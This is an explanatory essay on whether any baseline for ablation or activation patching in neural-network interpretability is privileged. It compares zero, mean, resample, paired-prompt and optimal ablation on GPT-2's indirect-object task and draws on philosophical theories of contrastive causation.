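# Whether any counterfactual baseline for neural network interventions is privileged

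## Replacing an activation: what an intervention on a network component is

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its parts. Its main experimental tool is the intervention. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the value one part has computed, lets the rest of the calculation run as usual, and compares the new output with the old one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, liken this to lesion studies in neuroscience, where losing an ability after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps produce it.

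Unlike a lesion, which destroys tissue, an intervention on a network component replaces its activation with another value, which the researcher has to choose. Researchers have used zero, the component's average value, its value on another input, random noise, and values found by optimisation. The size of the effect depends on this choice, often heavily. The chosen value, or distribution of values, is called the baseline. Researchers disagree about whether any baseline is privileged, meaning that comparing with it gives the component's effect without further qualification.

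### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments in this dispute use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network in turn adds something to every token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and uses vectors with 768 entries.

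Every layer makes its additions in two stages. First come the attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and so 144 in all. A head working at one token position takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, which is how facts about one word reach another. Then comes a block called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write out the update, which in plain notation is:

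stream after attention = stream before + head 1 + head 2 + … + head 12

stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP

After the last layer, the network rescales the final token's vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher singles out for study, such as a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of possible vectors. Researchers choose its size for practical reasons. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that knocking out whole MLP blocks in models of seven and eight billion parameters ruined the text, so they divided each block into quarters. A component's activation, written A(x), is its value on input x. For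 a neuron at one token position this is a single number, and for a head it is a vector.

### Setting an activation

To set component A to the value a on input x, the computer works through the network in order. It calculates everything before A as usual, writes a in the place of A's own output, and calculates everything after A from the altered state. Nothing upstream changes. Downstream components take a as input, their outputs may shift, and the shift can carry through to the end. The result is written

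M(x; do(A = a))

where M is the model and "do", a notation from the study of causal inference, marks a value that the experimenter imposes. Geiger and colleagues call this a hard intervention: it replaces the rule that normally determines a variable with a constant. They also point out that researchers can measure and manipulate the variables of a deep learning model with perfect precision, which nobody can do with brains or economies. The setting of the activation therefore never goes wrong in the way that a drug or an electrode can. If two laboratories set the same component on the same input and get different effects, they have chosen different values or scored the output differently.

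For a fixed input x, a component's response function maps each value a that the component could have to the output M(x; do(A = a)). At a = A(x), it gives the network's ordinary output, because the intervention changes nothing. An experiment with one baseline compares this output with the response function's value at another a, or with an average of its values at several.

Removing a component and putting nothing in its place is the same as setting its output to zero. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes how to skip a layer in a model of the Qwen family. Normally the stream after layer l is h + f(h), where h is the stream before it and f(h) is the layer's contribution. When the layer is skipped, the stream after it is just h, which is also the result of setting f(h) to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the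 Wild*, make the same observation about deleting a part from the network's graph of computations, and add that zero is an arbitrary value.

Training a second network without the component would avoid the need for a replacement value. But the remaining weights would adapt to the component's absence, so the results would be about a different network from the one being studied.

### A standard test case

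Wang and colleagues introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task on which most of these methods have been tested. A prompt names two people and then has one give something to the other, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

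They scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but gave the right name only 49% probability on average, since many words other than names could also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the model on the same task. This figure is lower probably because it counts more than the comparison between the two names.

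For interventions, Wang and colleagues needed prompts with the same grammar but without the information that solves the task. They filled the same templates with three unrelated names, and the resulting set of prompts is called the ABC distribution after those names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name is repeated, so no completion is correct. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved a clue the model uses, because every one of those prompts repeats a name.

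### The replacement rules

The table lists the six rules in common use. D is the reference distribution, the set of inputs from which a researcher takes means or samples. E is an average over random draws, and L is a loss, a number that grows as two outputs become more different.

| Rule | Value that replaces A(x) | Does it depend on x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | No |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)], with X′ drawn from D | No |
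| Resample ablation | A(X′), for one X′ drawn from D independently of x | No |
| Paired-prompt patching | A(π(x)), where π(x) is the prompt x with one chosen respect altered | Yes |
| Noise | A(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero | Yes |
| Optimal ablation | the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X; do(A = a)), M(X))], with X drawn from D | No |

An ablation is any intervention meant to remove a component's contribution. Li and Janson call an ablation total when the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, as it is in the rows marked "No". Under the other two rules, the replacement value can carry some information about x.

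The replacement rules have different effects on a head that writes the answer into the residual stream. Suppose its normal output on the flowers prompt is a vector that favours "Mary". Zero ablation removes that vector and adds nothing. Mean ablation over ABC prompts replaces it with an average of outputs for many names, which, as Wang and colleagues note, erases which name the head supplies but keeps the fact that it supplies a name. Resampling inserts the head's output from another prompt, which might favour "Nora". In paired-prompt patching, the researcher chooses the other prompt deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several such alterations for IOI. One keeps both names in place but makes Mary the giver, so the right answer becomes "John". Another makes a third person the giver, so no name recurs. Each alteration leaves different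 facts about the sentence unchanged, and the experiment cannot detect a component that deals only with the unchanged facts.

The names of the rules are less settled than the formulas. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for a patch from a deliberately chosen prompt, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), whereas Li and Janson use it for an independent random draw. The meaning of "noise" varies even more. Li and Janson describe it as noise added to the component's own value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the term for noise added to the input tokens' vectors before the first layer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) replaces the component's value with a draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, which makes the ablation total in Li and Janson's sense.

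The term "mean ablation" covers different kinds of average, as three studies of GPT-2 small on the IOI task show. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over ABC prompts, separately for each sentence template and token position, so that a verb's position got an average over verbs. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 ordinary IOI prompts, separately for each token position but with the templates mixed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* pooled all token positions of 96 IOI prompts into one average.

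### Removing one component, or everything else

The simplest experiment is to ablate one component and leave the rest of the network intact. A large effect indicates that the output depended on that component for those inputs. A small effect is harder to interpret, because other components can compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the answer into the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had previously done little of the copying now did it instead.

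The opposite experiment keeps a small set of components and ablates everything outside it. The set is called a circuit, and the claim under test is that it carries out some behaviour. In the notation above, with C for the circuit, the ablated network is

F(x) = M(x; do(A = ã for every component A outside C))

where ã is that component's replacement value. Faithfulness is the closeness of F to M. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, active at particular token positions, and mean-ablated the other heads while leaving the MLPs alone. The average logit difference came to within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%.

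Testing which components a model needs for an answer can pick out a different set from testing which components are enough to produce it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and counted each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as a separate component. For a typical prediction, there were 13 components that the model could not lose without changing its answer, yet 8 components were enough to produce the answer when every other component at that token position was set to zero.

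The choice of baseline affects the result far more in the circuit experiment. When a researcher ablates one head, the other 143 still respond to real inputs, so a poor replacement does limited harm. When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, most of what the remaining components receive is replacement values. The experiment will overstate the circuit's contribution if those values happen to supply something the behaviour needs, such as the information that a name should come next, and understate it if they disrupt the remaining components. The replacement value is only one of six design choices that Miller and colleagues identify in circuit experiments.

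### Measures of effect

Two measures are usual. Li and Janson use the ablation loss gap, the increase in average loss when the component changes from its own value to the replacement:

Δ = E[L(M(X; do(A = ã)), M(X))], with X drawn from D

The loss is typically the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ablated network's predictions and the full network's predictions, even if the full network is wrong. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so Δ cannot be negative. When a researcher instead measures loss against the correct answers, an ablation can appear to improve the network if the component reduced accuracy on this task while increasing it elsewhere.

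The other measure is the percentage of logit difference recovered, which Wang and colleagues used for their circuit and Miller and colleagues write as

100 × [F(x) correct − F(x) incorrect] / [M(x) correct − M(x) incorrect]

where "correct" and "incorrect" stand for the logits of the two names. At 100% the circuit separates the names exactly as well as the whole model does. Above 100% it separates them more sharply, and below zero it favours the wrong one. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences over all prompts before dividing. Dividing prompt by prompt and averaging afterwards gives another figure, since a prompt on which the full model barely separates the names has a denominator close to zero.

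A change that raises or lowers both names' logits equally does not affect the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda count this as an advantage, because it excludes components that only help predict that some name comes next. The Kullback–Leibler divergence reflects the effects of those components, along with every other change to the next-word probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out a weakness of the logit difference. It can increase because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, and general damage to the network can cause the latter.

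### One component, two readouts

A simple example shows how much an intervention's measured effect depends on the baseline. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. The next layer turns this value, a, into the network's output, and the effect is the mean squared change in that output. Consider two possible next layers, one that computes a − 5 and one that computes (a − 5)².

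| Replacement | Effect when the next layer computes a − 5 | Effect when it computes (a − 5)² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 576 |
| Mean (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Swap of 4 and 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Added noise, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0 |

The first readout is normally −1 or 1. Zero ablation makes it −5, a change of 4 or 6, so the average squared change is 26. Replacing the activation with its mean, 5, makes the readout 0, which is always a change of 1. A resampled value matches the original half the time and otherwise changes the readout by 2, so the average squared change is 2. The swap, which stands in for a paired prompt, always changes the readout by 2. No constant gives a smaller average squared change than the mean, which is consistent with Li and Janson's proof that the mean is the optimal constant for squared error and a linear readout.

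The second readout gives 1 whether the component outputs 4 or 6. Resampling and swapping therefore have no effect, and 4 and 6 are both optimal constants. Zero ablation changes the output to 25, a difference of 24, or 576 when squared. Mean ablation changes the output to 0, which the network never produces on a real input because the component never outputs 5.

The three methods give incompatible answers about which readout depends more on the component. Under mean ablation, the two readouts depend on it equally. Under resampling, only the first depends on it at all. Under zero ablation, the second depends on it about 22 times as much as the first. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because every figure is exact and both readouts are completely known. Resampling shows that the second readout ignores the difference between 4 and 6, and zero ablation shows that it would behave very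 differently if the component output zero.

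## What it would mean for one baseline to be privileged

For the readout (a − 5)², zero ablation gave an effect of 576 and resampling gave 0. Both are correct as comparisons. The readout was 1 when the component output 4, and it would have been 25 if the component had output 0 and still 1 if it had output 6. The two figures seem incompatible only if each is treated as *the* effect of the component.

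Such statements have the form "a rather than a* caused y rather than y*", where a is the component's actual activation, a* is the baseline, y is the actual output, and y* is the output when the component is set to a*. Calling one baseline privileged is a claim about how a* should be chosen, or about whether the choice matters. Philosophers have had much the same argument about ordinary causes.

### Causes with a stated alternative

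Schaffer argues in *Causal Contextualism* that a causal claim compares the cause and the effect with alternatives. His rough test is that c rather than c* causes e rather than e* if e* would have occurred had c* occurred.

One of his examples, which he credits to Christopher Hitchcock, is a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" brings it slowly to the station, and "express" brings it there quickly. Suppose someone sets the switch to local and the passengers arrive. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive, but setting it to local rather than express did not, since they would have arrived either way. It did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. The switch was set only once, so these three verdicts differ because of the alternatives being compared. The readout (a − 5)² has the same structure. If a component outputs 4, replacing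 that value with 6 leaves the readout unchanged, as express leaves the arrival unchanged, while replacing it with 0 changes the readout, as broken prevents the arrival.

Researchers also choose an alternative for the effect, usually through their measure. If they score the flowers prompt by logit difference, they are asking why the model favours "Mary" over "John", whereas if they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they are asking why it gives these next-word probabilities rather than any others. Two researchers who use the same baseline can therefore report different effects.

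Hitchcock (1996), in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, brought together two largely separate bodies of work on how stressing a word changes what a sentence conveys, one about causal claims and the other about explanations. Schaffer illustrates the effect with Socrates: "his drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death" sounds right, but "his drinking hemlock *at dusk* caused his death" sounds wrong, because the stress suggests a different alternative in each. Hitchcock explains both uses within a probabilistic theory of causation. In the simplest such theory, a cause raises the probability of its effect, which it can do only relative to an alternative. A probabilistic theory suits language models well because they output probabilities.

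In some fields a rule supplies the alternative. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that a court deciding whether a breach of duty caused harm should ask whether the plaintiff would have fared better if the defendant had acted lawfully, rather than simply imagine the breach away. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, retell Schaffer's example of a lifeguard who naps on duty while a boy drowns. The court compares the nap with keeping watch, not with wandering off to smoke a cigarette, because that would also breach the lifeguard's duty. *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* (Broadbent 2009) also gives a contrastive account and concludes that what counts as a factual cause is partly a legal question.

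A network component has no duties, but a practical purpose can also privilege a baseline. An engineer who plans to skip a layer knows that its contribution will then be zero, so zero is the relevant baseline for deciding whether to skip it. A researcher who only wants to know what the layer does has not yet specified an alternative to compare it with.

### Whether the facts can supply the alternative

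Schaffer also defends the stronger thesis that the plain sentence "c causes e" can be true in one conversation and false in another, because the conversation supplies the missing alternatives. Forest rangers investigating a fire will deny that oxygen caused it, while visitors from a planet without oxygen might say that it did. Schaffer argues that the rangers are not merely dismissing an irrelevant truth, since people do not usually deny irrelevant truths.

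Montminy and Russo's *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (2015) replies that "c causes e" has the same truth conditions in every conversation. Roughly, it is true if both events occur and some relevant alteration of c would have led to a significantly different outcome. Removing c altogether is always a relevant alteration, and so is any change short of that, such as putting 9 milligrams of poison in the coffee instead of 10. Norms about what usually happens, how a device should work and what people have reason to do add further relevant alterations, so a gardener's failure to water the flowers caused them to wilt and the Queen's failure did not. These norms do not vary with who is talking, so oxygen was a cause of the fire even for the rangers, who were looking for *the* cause. In the switch example, Montminy and Russo argue, Schaffer has changed the facts between his two conversations. If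 the switch stood at broken beforehand, moving it to local caused the arrival, whatever anyone had in mind. If broken was only a remote possibility, it arguably did not. They say that some people who deny true causal claims mean something narrower, as when someone says that Roger, who has scraped his knee, is not going to die, meaning that the scrape won't kill him.

Both sides accept that a cause makes a difference compared with some alternative, but they disagree about whether the circumstances or the conversation determines which alternatives count. For networks, invariantism would mean looking for the baseline in the network and its training rather than in the researcher's interests. The norms that Montminy and Russo list would then pick out several baselines. Going by what usually happens would select the mean or a resampled value, and going by complete removal would select zero, if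 a component set to zero really is absent. Their theory allows several baselines, since a cause needs only one relevant alteration that makes a significant difference. But an effect size needs either a single baseline or a rule for combining several, so their account could be right about the word "causes" without settling how to measure an effect.

### The response function

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that interpretability research takes counterfactual theories of causation for granted. Of these theories, James Woodward's interventionism is the closest to the field's practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that, under interventionism, X is a total cause of Y if at least one setting of X would change Y. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply interventionism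 to language models and describe ablation as the simplest kind of intervention.

This yes-or-no claim needs no baseline, because it requires only that some pair of values makes a difference. It is also very weak. In a transformer, almost any component would pass, since a large enough vector written into the residual stream will swamp everything else there. What researchers usually want is the size of the effect, and that depends on the response function, R(a) = M(x; do(A = a)). Nothing in this formula refers to zero, a dataset or a second prompt, so the response function has no baseline. An effect size is a difference between two of its points:

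effect = R(A(x)) − R(a*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a causal effect as the difference between the values of Y under two settings of X in the same circumstances. It contrasts this with the definition by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the "do" notation. Pearl defines a causal effect as the distribution of Y when X is set to a single value, which requires no comparison. But that distribution also reflects every other cause of Y. If Y = bX + U, where U stands for the other causes, setting X to x gives bx + U, though one might expect the effect of X to be bx alone. Similarly, setting a transformer's attention head to the value it already has reproduces the ordinary output, which also reflects all the other heads and the MLPs. Isolating the head's contribution requires subtracting the output under a second setting of the head.

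Replacing the baseline a* with another value b* changes the effect by R(a*) − R(b*), which does not depend on the component's actual value. This amount varies between components, so changing the baseline can reverse their ranking. Suppose the output is normally 10, but falls to 9 when component P is set to its mean and to 2 when P is set to zero. For component Q, it falls to 6 and 5 respectively. The effects are then 1 for P and 4 for Q under mean ablation, but 8 for P and 5 for Q under zero ablation.

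When the response function R is a straight line, its slope is the same everywhere and fully describes how the output responds to changes in activation, whatever the baseline. When R curves, the slope depends on where one measures it. For example, the slope of (a − 5)² is −2 at a = 4, 0 at a = 5 and 2 at a = 6. Li and Janson choose not to measure importance by gradients because a gradient describes the network near one point and can misrepresent a component's overall importance. Even when R is a straight line, the slope alone does not determine how much a component contributes on a given input, because that also depends on how far its activation is from the baseline value.

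A researcher can measure any point of the response function by running the network. Geiger and colleagues remark that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. But there are too many to tabulate. Trying ten settings for each entry of a 768-entry vector would take 10^768 runs for a single input. Published effects are therefore summaries, usually averages over inputs and often over replacement values. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the selection of interventions as the population of tests over which a metric is averaged, and adds that it is "not a new causal semantics". Laboratories that use different baselines have sampled different points of the response function, so they need not disagree about any of its values.

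### Five meanings of "privileged"

The strongest version of the claim is that one baseline is correct for every question about a component's effect. Two legitimate questions with different correct baselines would refute it. The engineer who wants to skip a component and the researcher who wants to know whether the next layer distinguishes 4 from 6 appear to ask such questions. A defender of the claim would have to show that one of these questions is not about the component's effect.

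A more modest claim is that a baseline is correct once the question is precise. Li and Janson defend optimal ablation in this way. They ask how well the model could have performed on a task without the component, where "without" means using a value with no information about the input and "how well" means the best achievable performance. A short proof then shows that the constant that minimises the loss gives the answer. Someone who rejects the baseline has to reject the question or its formulation. In paired-prompt patching, choosing the question is almost the same as choosing the baseline. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments alter either the correct option's symbol or its content.

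A baseline can also be privileged as a default, so that anyone who uses another baseline has to explain why. A single case where the default works badly does not refute this claim. A better objection would be that the default misleads researchers more often than some alternative would. Schaffer describes a family of theories that could support a default. These theories treat causes and effects as departures from a system's normal behaviour, so someone who thinks that a component has a normal state might use that state as the default.

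Sometimes a baseline matters only because every method in a comparison shares it. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained models to carry out a behaviour through fewer connections, then compared the resulting circuits with those that other methods find in models without this training. Every method replaced a removed connection's activation with its value on a paired prompt. The trained models had smaller circuits than the strongest published alternative in 30 of 32 settings. If one method had used zeros and another paired prompts, the difference in size could have come from the baseline. The paper's reason for avoiding zeros is that they produce unfamiliar activations, but the comparison required only that every method use the same baseline.

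Finally, there may be no need to choose a baseline, because all admissible baselines give the same answer. Weber and De Bal show how this can happen in genetics. A guinea pig with the gene pair BB or Bb is black, and one with bb is white. Either alternative would have made a white animal black, so "having bb caused it to be white" is true without naming the alternative. For a black animal with BB, having BB rather than bb made a difference to its colour, but having BB rather than Bb did not. Leaving out the alternative is therefore harmless for the white animal but confusing for the black one, although the same laws of inheritance apply to both.

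Researchers have to check case by case whether a neural network resembles the white guinea pig or the black one. *FlyHack* (2026) reports that effect sizes depended on the intervention in flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system that uses the real animal's wiring. It concludes that claims about mechanisms should state the intervention for which they hold. Anyone can make the "admissible" baselines agree by excluding those that give different results, so the grounds for exclusion have to be set first.

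People can agree about one of these claims and disagree about another. Suppose Ruth and Omar are studying the component that outputs 4 or 6 and feeds the readout (a − 5)². They agree that resampling correctly shows whether the readout uses the difference between 4 and 6, and that zero ablation correctly shows what would happen if an engineer skipped the component and added nothing in its place. Both are willing to enter a benchmark in which everyone resamples. But Ruth thinks that a paper reporting "the effect" without naming a baseline should mean the effect under resampling, because most readers want to know which information the network uses. Omar thinks that no baseline should be the default and that such a report is incomplete. They disagree only about the default, so evidence about how readers interpret such reports might help. Running the network again would not, since they already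 agree on its whole response function.

### Tests for a baseline

Arguments for particular baselines appeal to a small number of requirements:

- The replacement removes the information that the component carries about the input. Total ablation guarantees this by definition.
- The replacement inserts no false information. Li and Janson call a failure of this kind spoofing, and it takes two forms. The network may treat the input as though it were a different one. Or the new value may clash with what other components carry, so that the network treats the input in a way it never treated any training example.
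- The network stays in states that it could reach on some input, a concern of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).
- The effect does not change when someone merely recodes the activations, for example by adding 5 to a component's output and subtracting 5 in the next layer.
- The baseline needs no arbitrary dataset. Means, resampled values and optimal constants all depend on a reference distribution, and zero does not.
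- The comparison answers the question that the researcher asked.

Whether a baseline meets the first five requirements does not depend on what we want to know about the component, so they are the natural place to look for an argument that one baseline is correct for every question, or at least a good default. The case for a baseline that is correct only once the question is precise rests entirely on the last requirement.

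These requirements sometimes conflict, and when they do, they cannot make any baseline correct for every question. Suppose a component feeds a layer that determines the verb form, and its only outputs are 4 for a singular subject and 6 for a plural one. A replacement that is independent of the input must be equally likely to be 6 for singular and plural subjects. If it is also always a value the component can reach, it will sometimes indicate that a singular subject is plural, or the reverse. Reachable values avoid this false information only if every 4 stays 4 and every 6 stays 6, which removes nothing. A constant value of 5 is independent of the input and indicates neither singular nor plural, but no input produces it. Every possible replacement therefore fails at least one of the first three requirements.

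The conflict would disappear if the component had a third, neutral value that it took before the subject of a sentence appeared. Researchers would have to find out whether real components have such values.

Paired prompts show a similar conflict in practice. Li and Janson think that researchers use them so widely mainly because an altered prompt shares most of its tokens with the original, which makes the replacement less likely to clash with the rest of the network's state. But the replacement then depends on the input and can reveal information about it. For example, if the altered version of the flowers prompt makes Mary the giver, the replacement value for a head that writes the answer favours "John". A later layer that always received the wrong one of the two names could in principle work out the right one by elimination. A resampled value reveals nothing about the input, but it may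 favour "Nora", who does not appear in the sentence.

Li and Janson measured how much this matters for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. Their paired prompts kept the original sentence but replaced its names with random, distinct ones. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the effect under paired prompts, but only 17.7% of the effect under resampling. Resampling and optimal ablation both remove all the information the component carries about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the whole gap between them to spoofing. By their account, more than four-fifths of the median component's effect under resampling came from what the replacement inserted. That share is error if a researcher is measuring how much the model needs the component's information, but it is part of the result if the researcher wants to know how the model behaves when a component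 supplies a value from the wrong sentence.

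## Zero as the absence of a component

Zero has an obvious claim to be a privileged baseline because zeroing a component amounts to deleting it, while any other baseline puts something in its place. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, justifies its use of zeros this way. The network's final state is a sum of what its layers have added, so dropping every term after layer k leaves what the first k layers contributed. The method requires no extra training or reference dataset.

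Engineers also remove components permanently when they prune a network to make it smaller and faster, and a pruned component contributes zero from then on. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared zero with the mean in image classifiers by overwriting more and more of the networks' feature maps (the grids of values that a filter computes across a picture). Zeros did significantly less damage than means. One likely reason is that many image networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative, so the next layer routinely receives zeros.

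Dropout is a weaker reason to treat zero as the privileged baseline. This training method sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them, but it normally zeroes single numbers rather than whole components. If it zeroes each number independently with probability 0.1, the probability that all 64 numbers in the output of a GPT-2 head are zeroed together is 10^-64. Dropout also scales up the remaining numbers to keep the expected total the same, which zero ablation does not do. Many recent language models were trained without dropout.

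To delete an attention head, its output must be zeroed before it is mixed with the outputs of other heads. An attention layer in GPT-2 small joins the 64-number outputs of its 12 heads into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a block of 64 numbers after this multiplication, which removes a little of every head. On a word-copying task, the effects this code gave for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with those from zeroing each head's output before the multiplication (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

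### Moving a constant

Even a correct deletion depends on where the network keeps its constants. The component that outputs 4 or 6, followed by a layer that computes a − 5, had an effect of 26 under zero ablation. The same network can be written differently:

1. Subtract 5 from the component's output, so that it outputs −1 or 1.
2. Add 5 back at the start of the next layer. That layer now computes (a + 5) − 5, which is just a.
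3. Check the readout. It is −1 wherever the component used to output 4, and 1 wherever it used to output 6, exactly as before.
4. Set the component to zero. The readout changes from −1 or 1 to 0, so the average squared change is 1.

The effect has fallen from 26 to 1, although the network computes the same function. Adding a constant c to the component and subtracting it in the next layer gives an effect of 1 + (5 + c)², so a suitable c can produce any effect of 1 or more. For the other readout, (a − 5)², the shift of 5 reduces the effect from 576 to 1.

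GPT-2 contains constants of this kind. Each of its attention heads adds a fixed bias vector to the information it takes from every token position. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, its weighted average includes that vector exactly once for any input. Moving the vector's contribution from the head to the bias of the whole attention layer therefore doesn't change the model's predictions. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, does this by default when it loads a model. Zeroing a head in the loaded model leaves the constant in place, whereas zeroing the same head in the original model removes it.

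A defender of zero can reply that the constant belongs to the component in one version and to a later part in the other, so deleting the component should have different consequences. That is correct for an engineer who is about to delete it. But it means that zero ablation measures both what the component computes from the input and how much of the network's constant background happens to be stored there. A researcher interested only in what the component computes has no reason to include the constant.

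### Which recodings each rule survives

The same test applies to the other rules. Suppose the recoded component outputs T(A) instead of A, where T is any invertible function, and the next layer undoes T before using the value. A rule has the same effect in both networks if its replacement value in the new network is T applied to its replacement value in the old one, because the next layer then recovers the old replacement value.

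| Rule | What has to hold | Recodings that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | T(0) = 0 | Linear ones, such as rotating or stretching |
| Mean | E[T(A)] = T(E[A]) | Affine ones: a linear map plus a constant |
| Resample | The new value is T(A(X′)), which is always true | Any invertible one |
| Optimal | The search covers the same set of possible values, which is always true | Any invertible one |

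The recoding doesn't change the lowest loss that optimal ablation can achieve, because it relabels the candidate constants without adding or removing any.

Some nonlinear recodings also leave zero unchanged. Cubing does, but it changes the mean. The values 4 and 6 become 64 and 216, which average 140, and the cube root of 140 is about 5.19 instead of 5. For the readout a − 5, the effect under mean ablation rises from 1 to about 1.04.

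Whether this should count against the mean depends on which recodings matter. A transformer adds its components' outputs in the residual stream. Shifting constants between components preserves the sum, as does applying one linear map to all of them, but cubing each output does not. A transformer with cubed outputs would need a different architecture to compute the same function. Recodings that fit the existing architecture don't change the result of replacing a component's output with its mean, but even a shift can change the result of replacing it with zero.

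### Whether training fixes the zero point

Nobody shifts a network's activations at random after training, so perhaps training has already put zero somewhere meaningful. There is some evidence of this for weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged a small Gemma model by replacing weights with either zeros or the mean of the whole weight matrix. The means were tiny compared with the weights they replaced, and the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the two methods typically differed by about 2%. However, activations can have a nonzero average even when the weights average zero, because the inputs that the weights multiply can contain constants.

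*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean baselines for activations by ablating the 1% of units most involved in telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the drops in accuracy under the two baselines were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999), and the mean activations were within about a ten-thousandth of zero. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means were often well away from zero. This supports the reply for some models, but not for GPT-2, which was used in most of the IOI experiments. Even for the others, the support is uncertain because the paper describes its replacement value as the mean over all units in all layers. If this was a single pooled number, positive and negative units could have cancelled, and individual units need not be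 centred at zero.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, examined individual neurons. They gave four models, including a Llama and a Mistral, true and false versions of the same statements. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference in the true-or-false verdict. They then described every replacement value v as a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

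A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its value on the current version of a statement, −1 sets it to its value on the other version, and 0 sets it to the midpoint between them. Zero ablation is a dose of 2m/Δ, where m is the midpoint and Δ is the neuron's value on the other version minus its value on the current one. It is therefore neutral only when the midpoint is zero, and Ahmad and colleagues report that task-specialised units "rarely rest at zero".

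For the component that outputs 4 or 6, zero ablation gives a dose of 5 on inputs that produce 4 and −5 on inputs that produce 6. Because 0 is below 4, the replacement amplifies the usual signal fivefold in the first case, and in the second it reverses the signal and makes it five times as large. A model's average activation could be close to zero even if the neurons that a researcher most wants to ablate behave like this.

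Architecture might fix the zero point where training does not, because a network without bias parameters has no obvious place to store a constant moved out of a component. Oskin's model has no bias terms, but when Oskin added a neuron that needed an off state, Oskin was able to build a bias for it from directions already present in the layer. Constants can therefore exist without dedicated parameters, and Oskin concludes that a transformer "has no null value" for a component's output. Some researchers use zero without disputing this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zeros for its main experiments, acknowledges that there is no reason to expect them to be neutral, and repeats the experiments with means.

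### What zeroing does inside a transformer

Zeroing a component removes both the constant part of its output and the part that varies with the input. Wang and colleagues suspected that later components rely on the average activation as an implicit bias, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head always adds 100 to the residual stream. This output carries no information about the input, but zeroing the head could badly damage the model because later layers depend on the 100. The first layer of the model studied in the paper seems to have been similar. Replacing its heads' outputs with their means raised the model's squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and at least one head seemed to write in a single direction, much as a bias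 would. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) also warns that an unexpected zero may send "a strong idiosyncratic signal" to the next part of the network.

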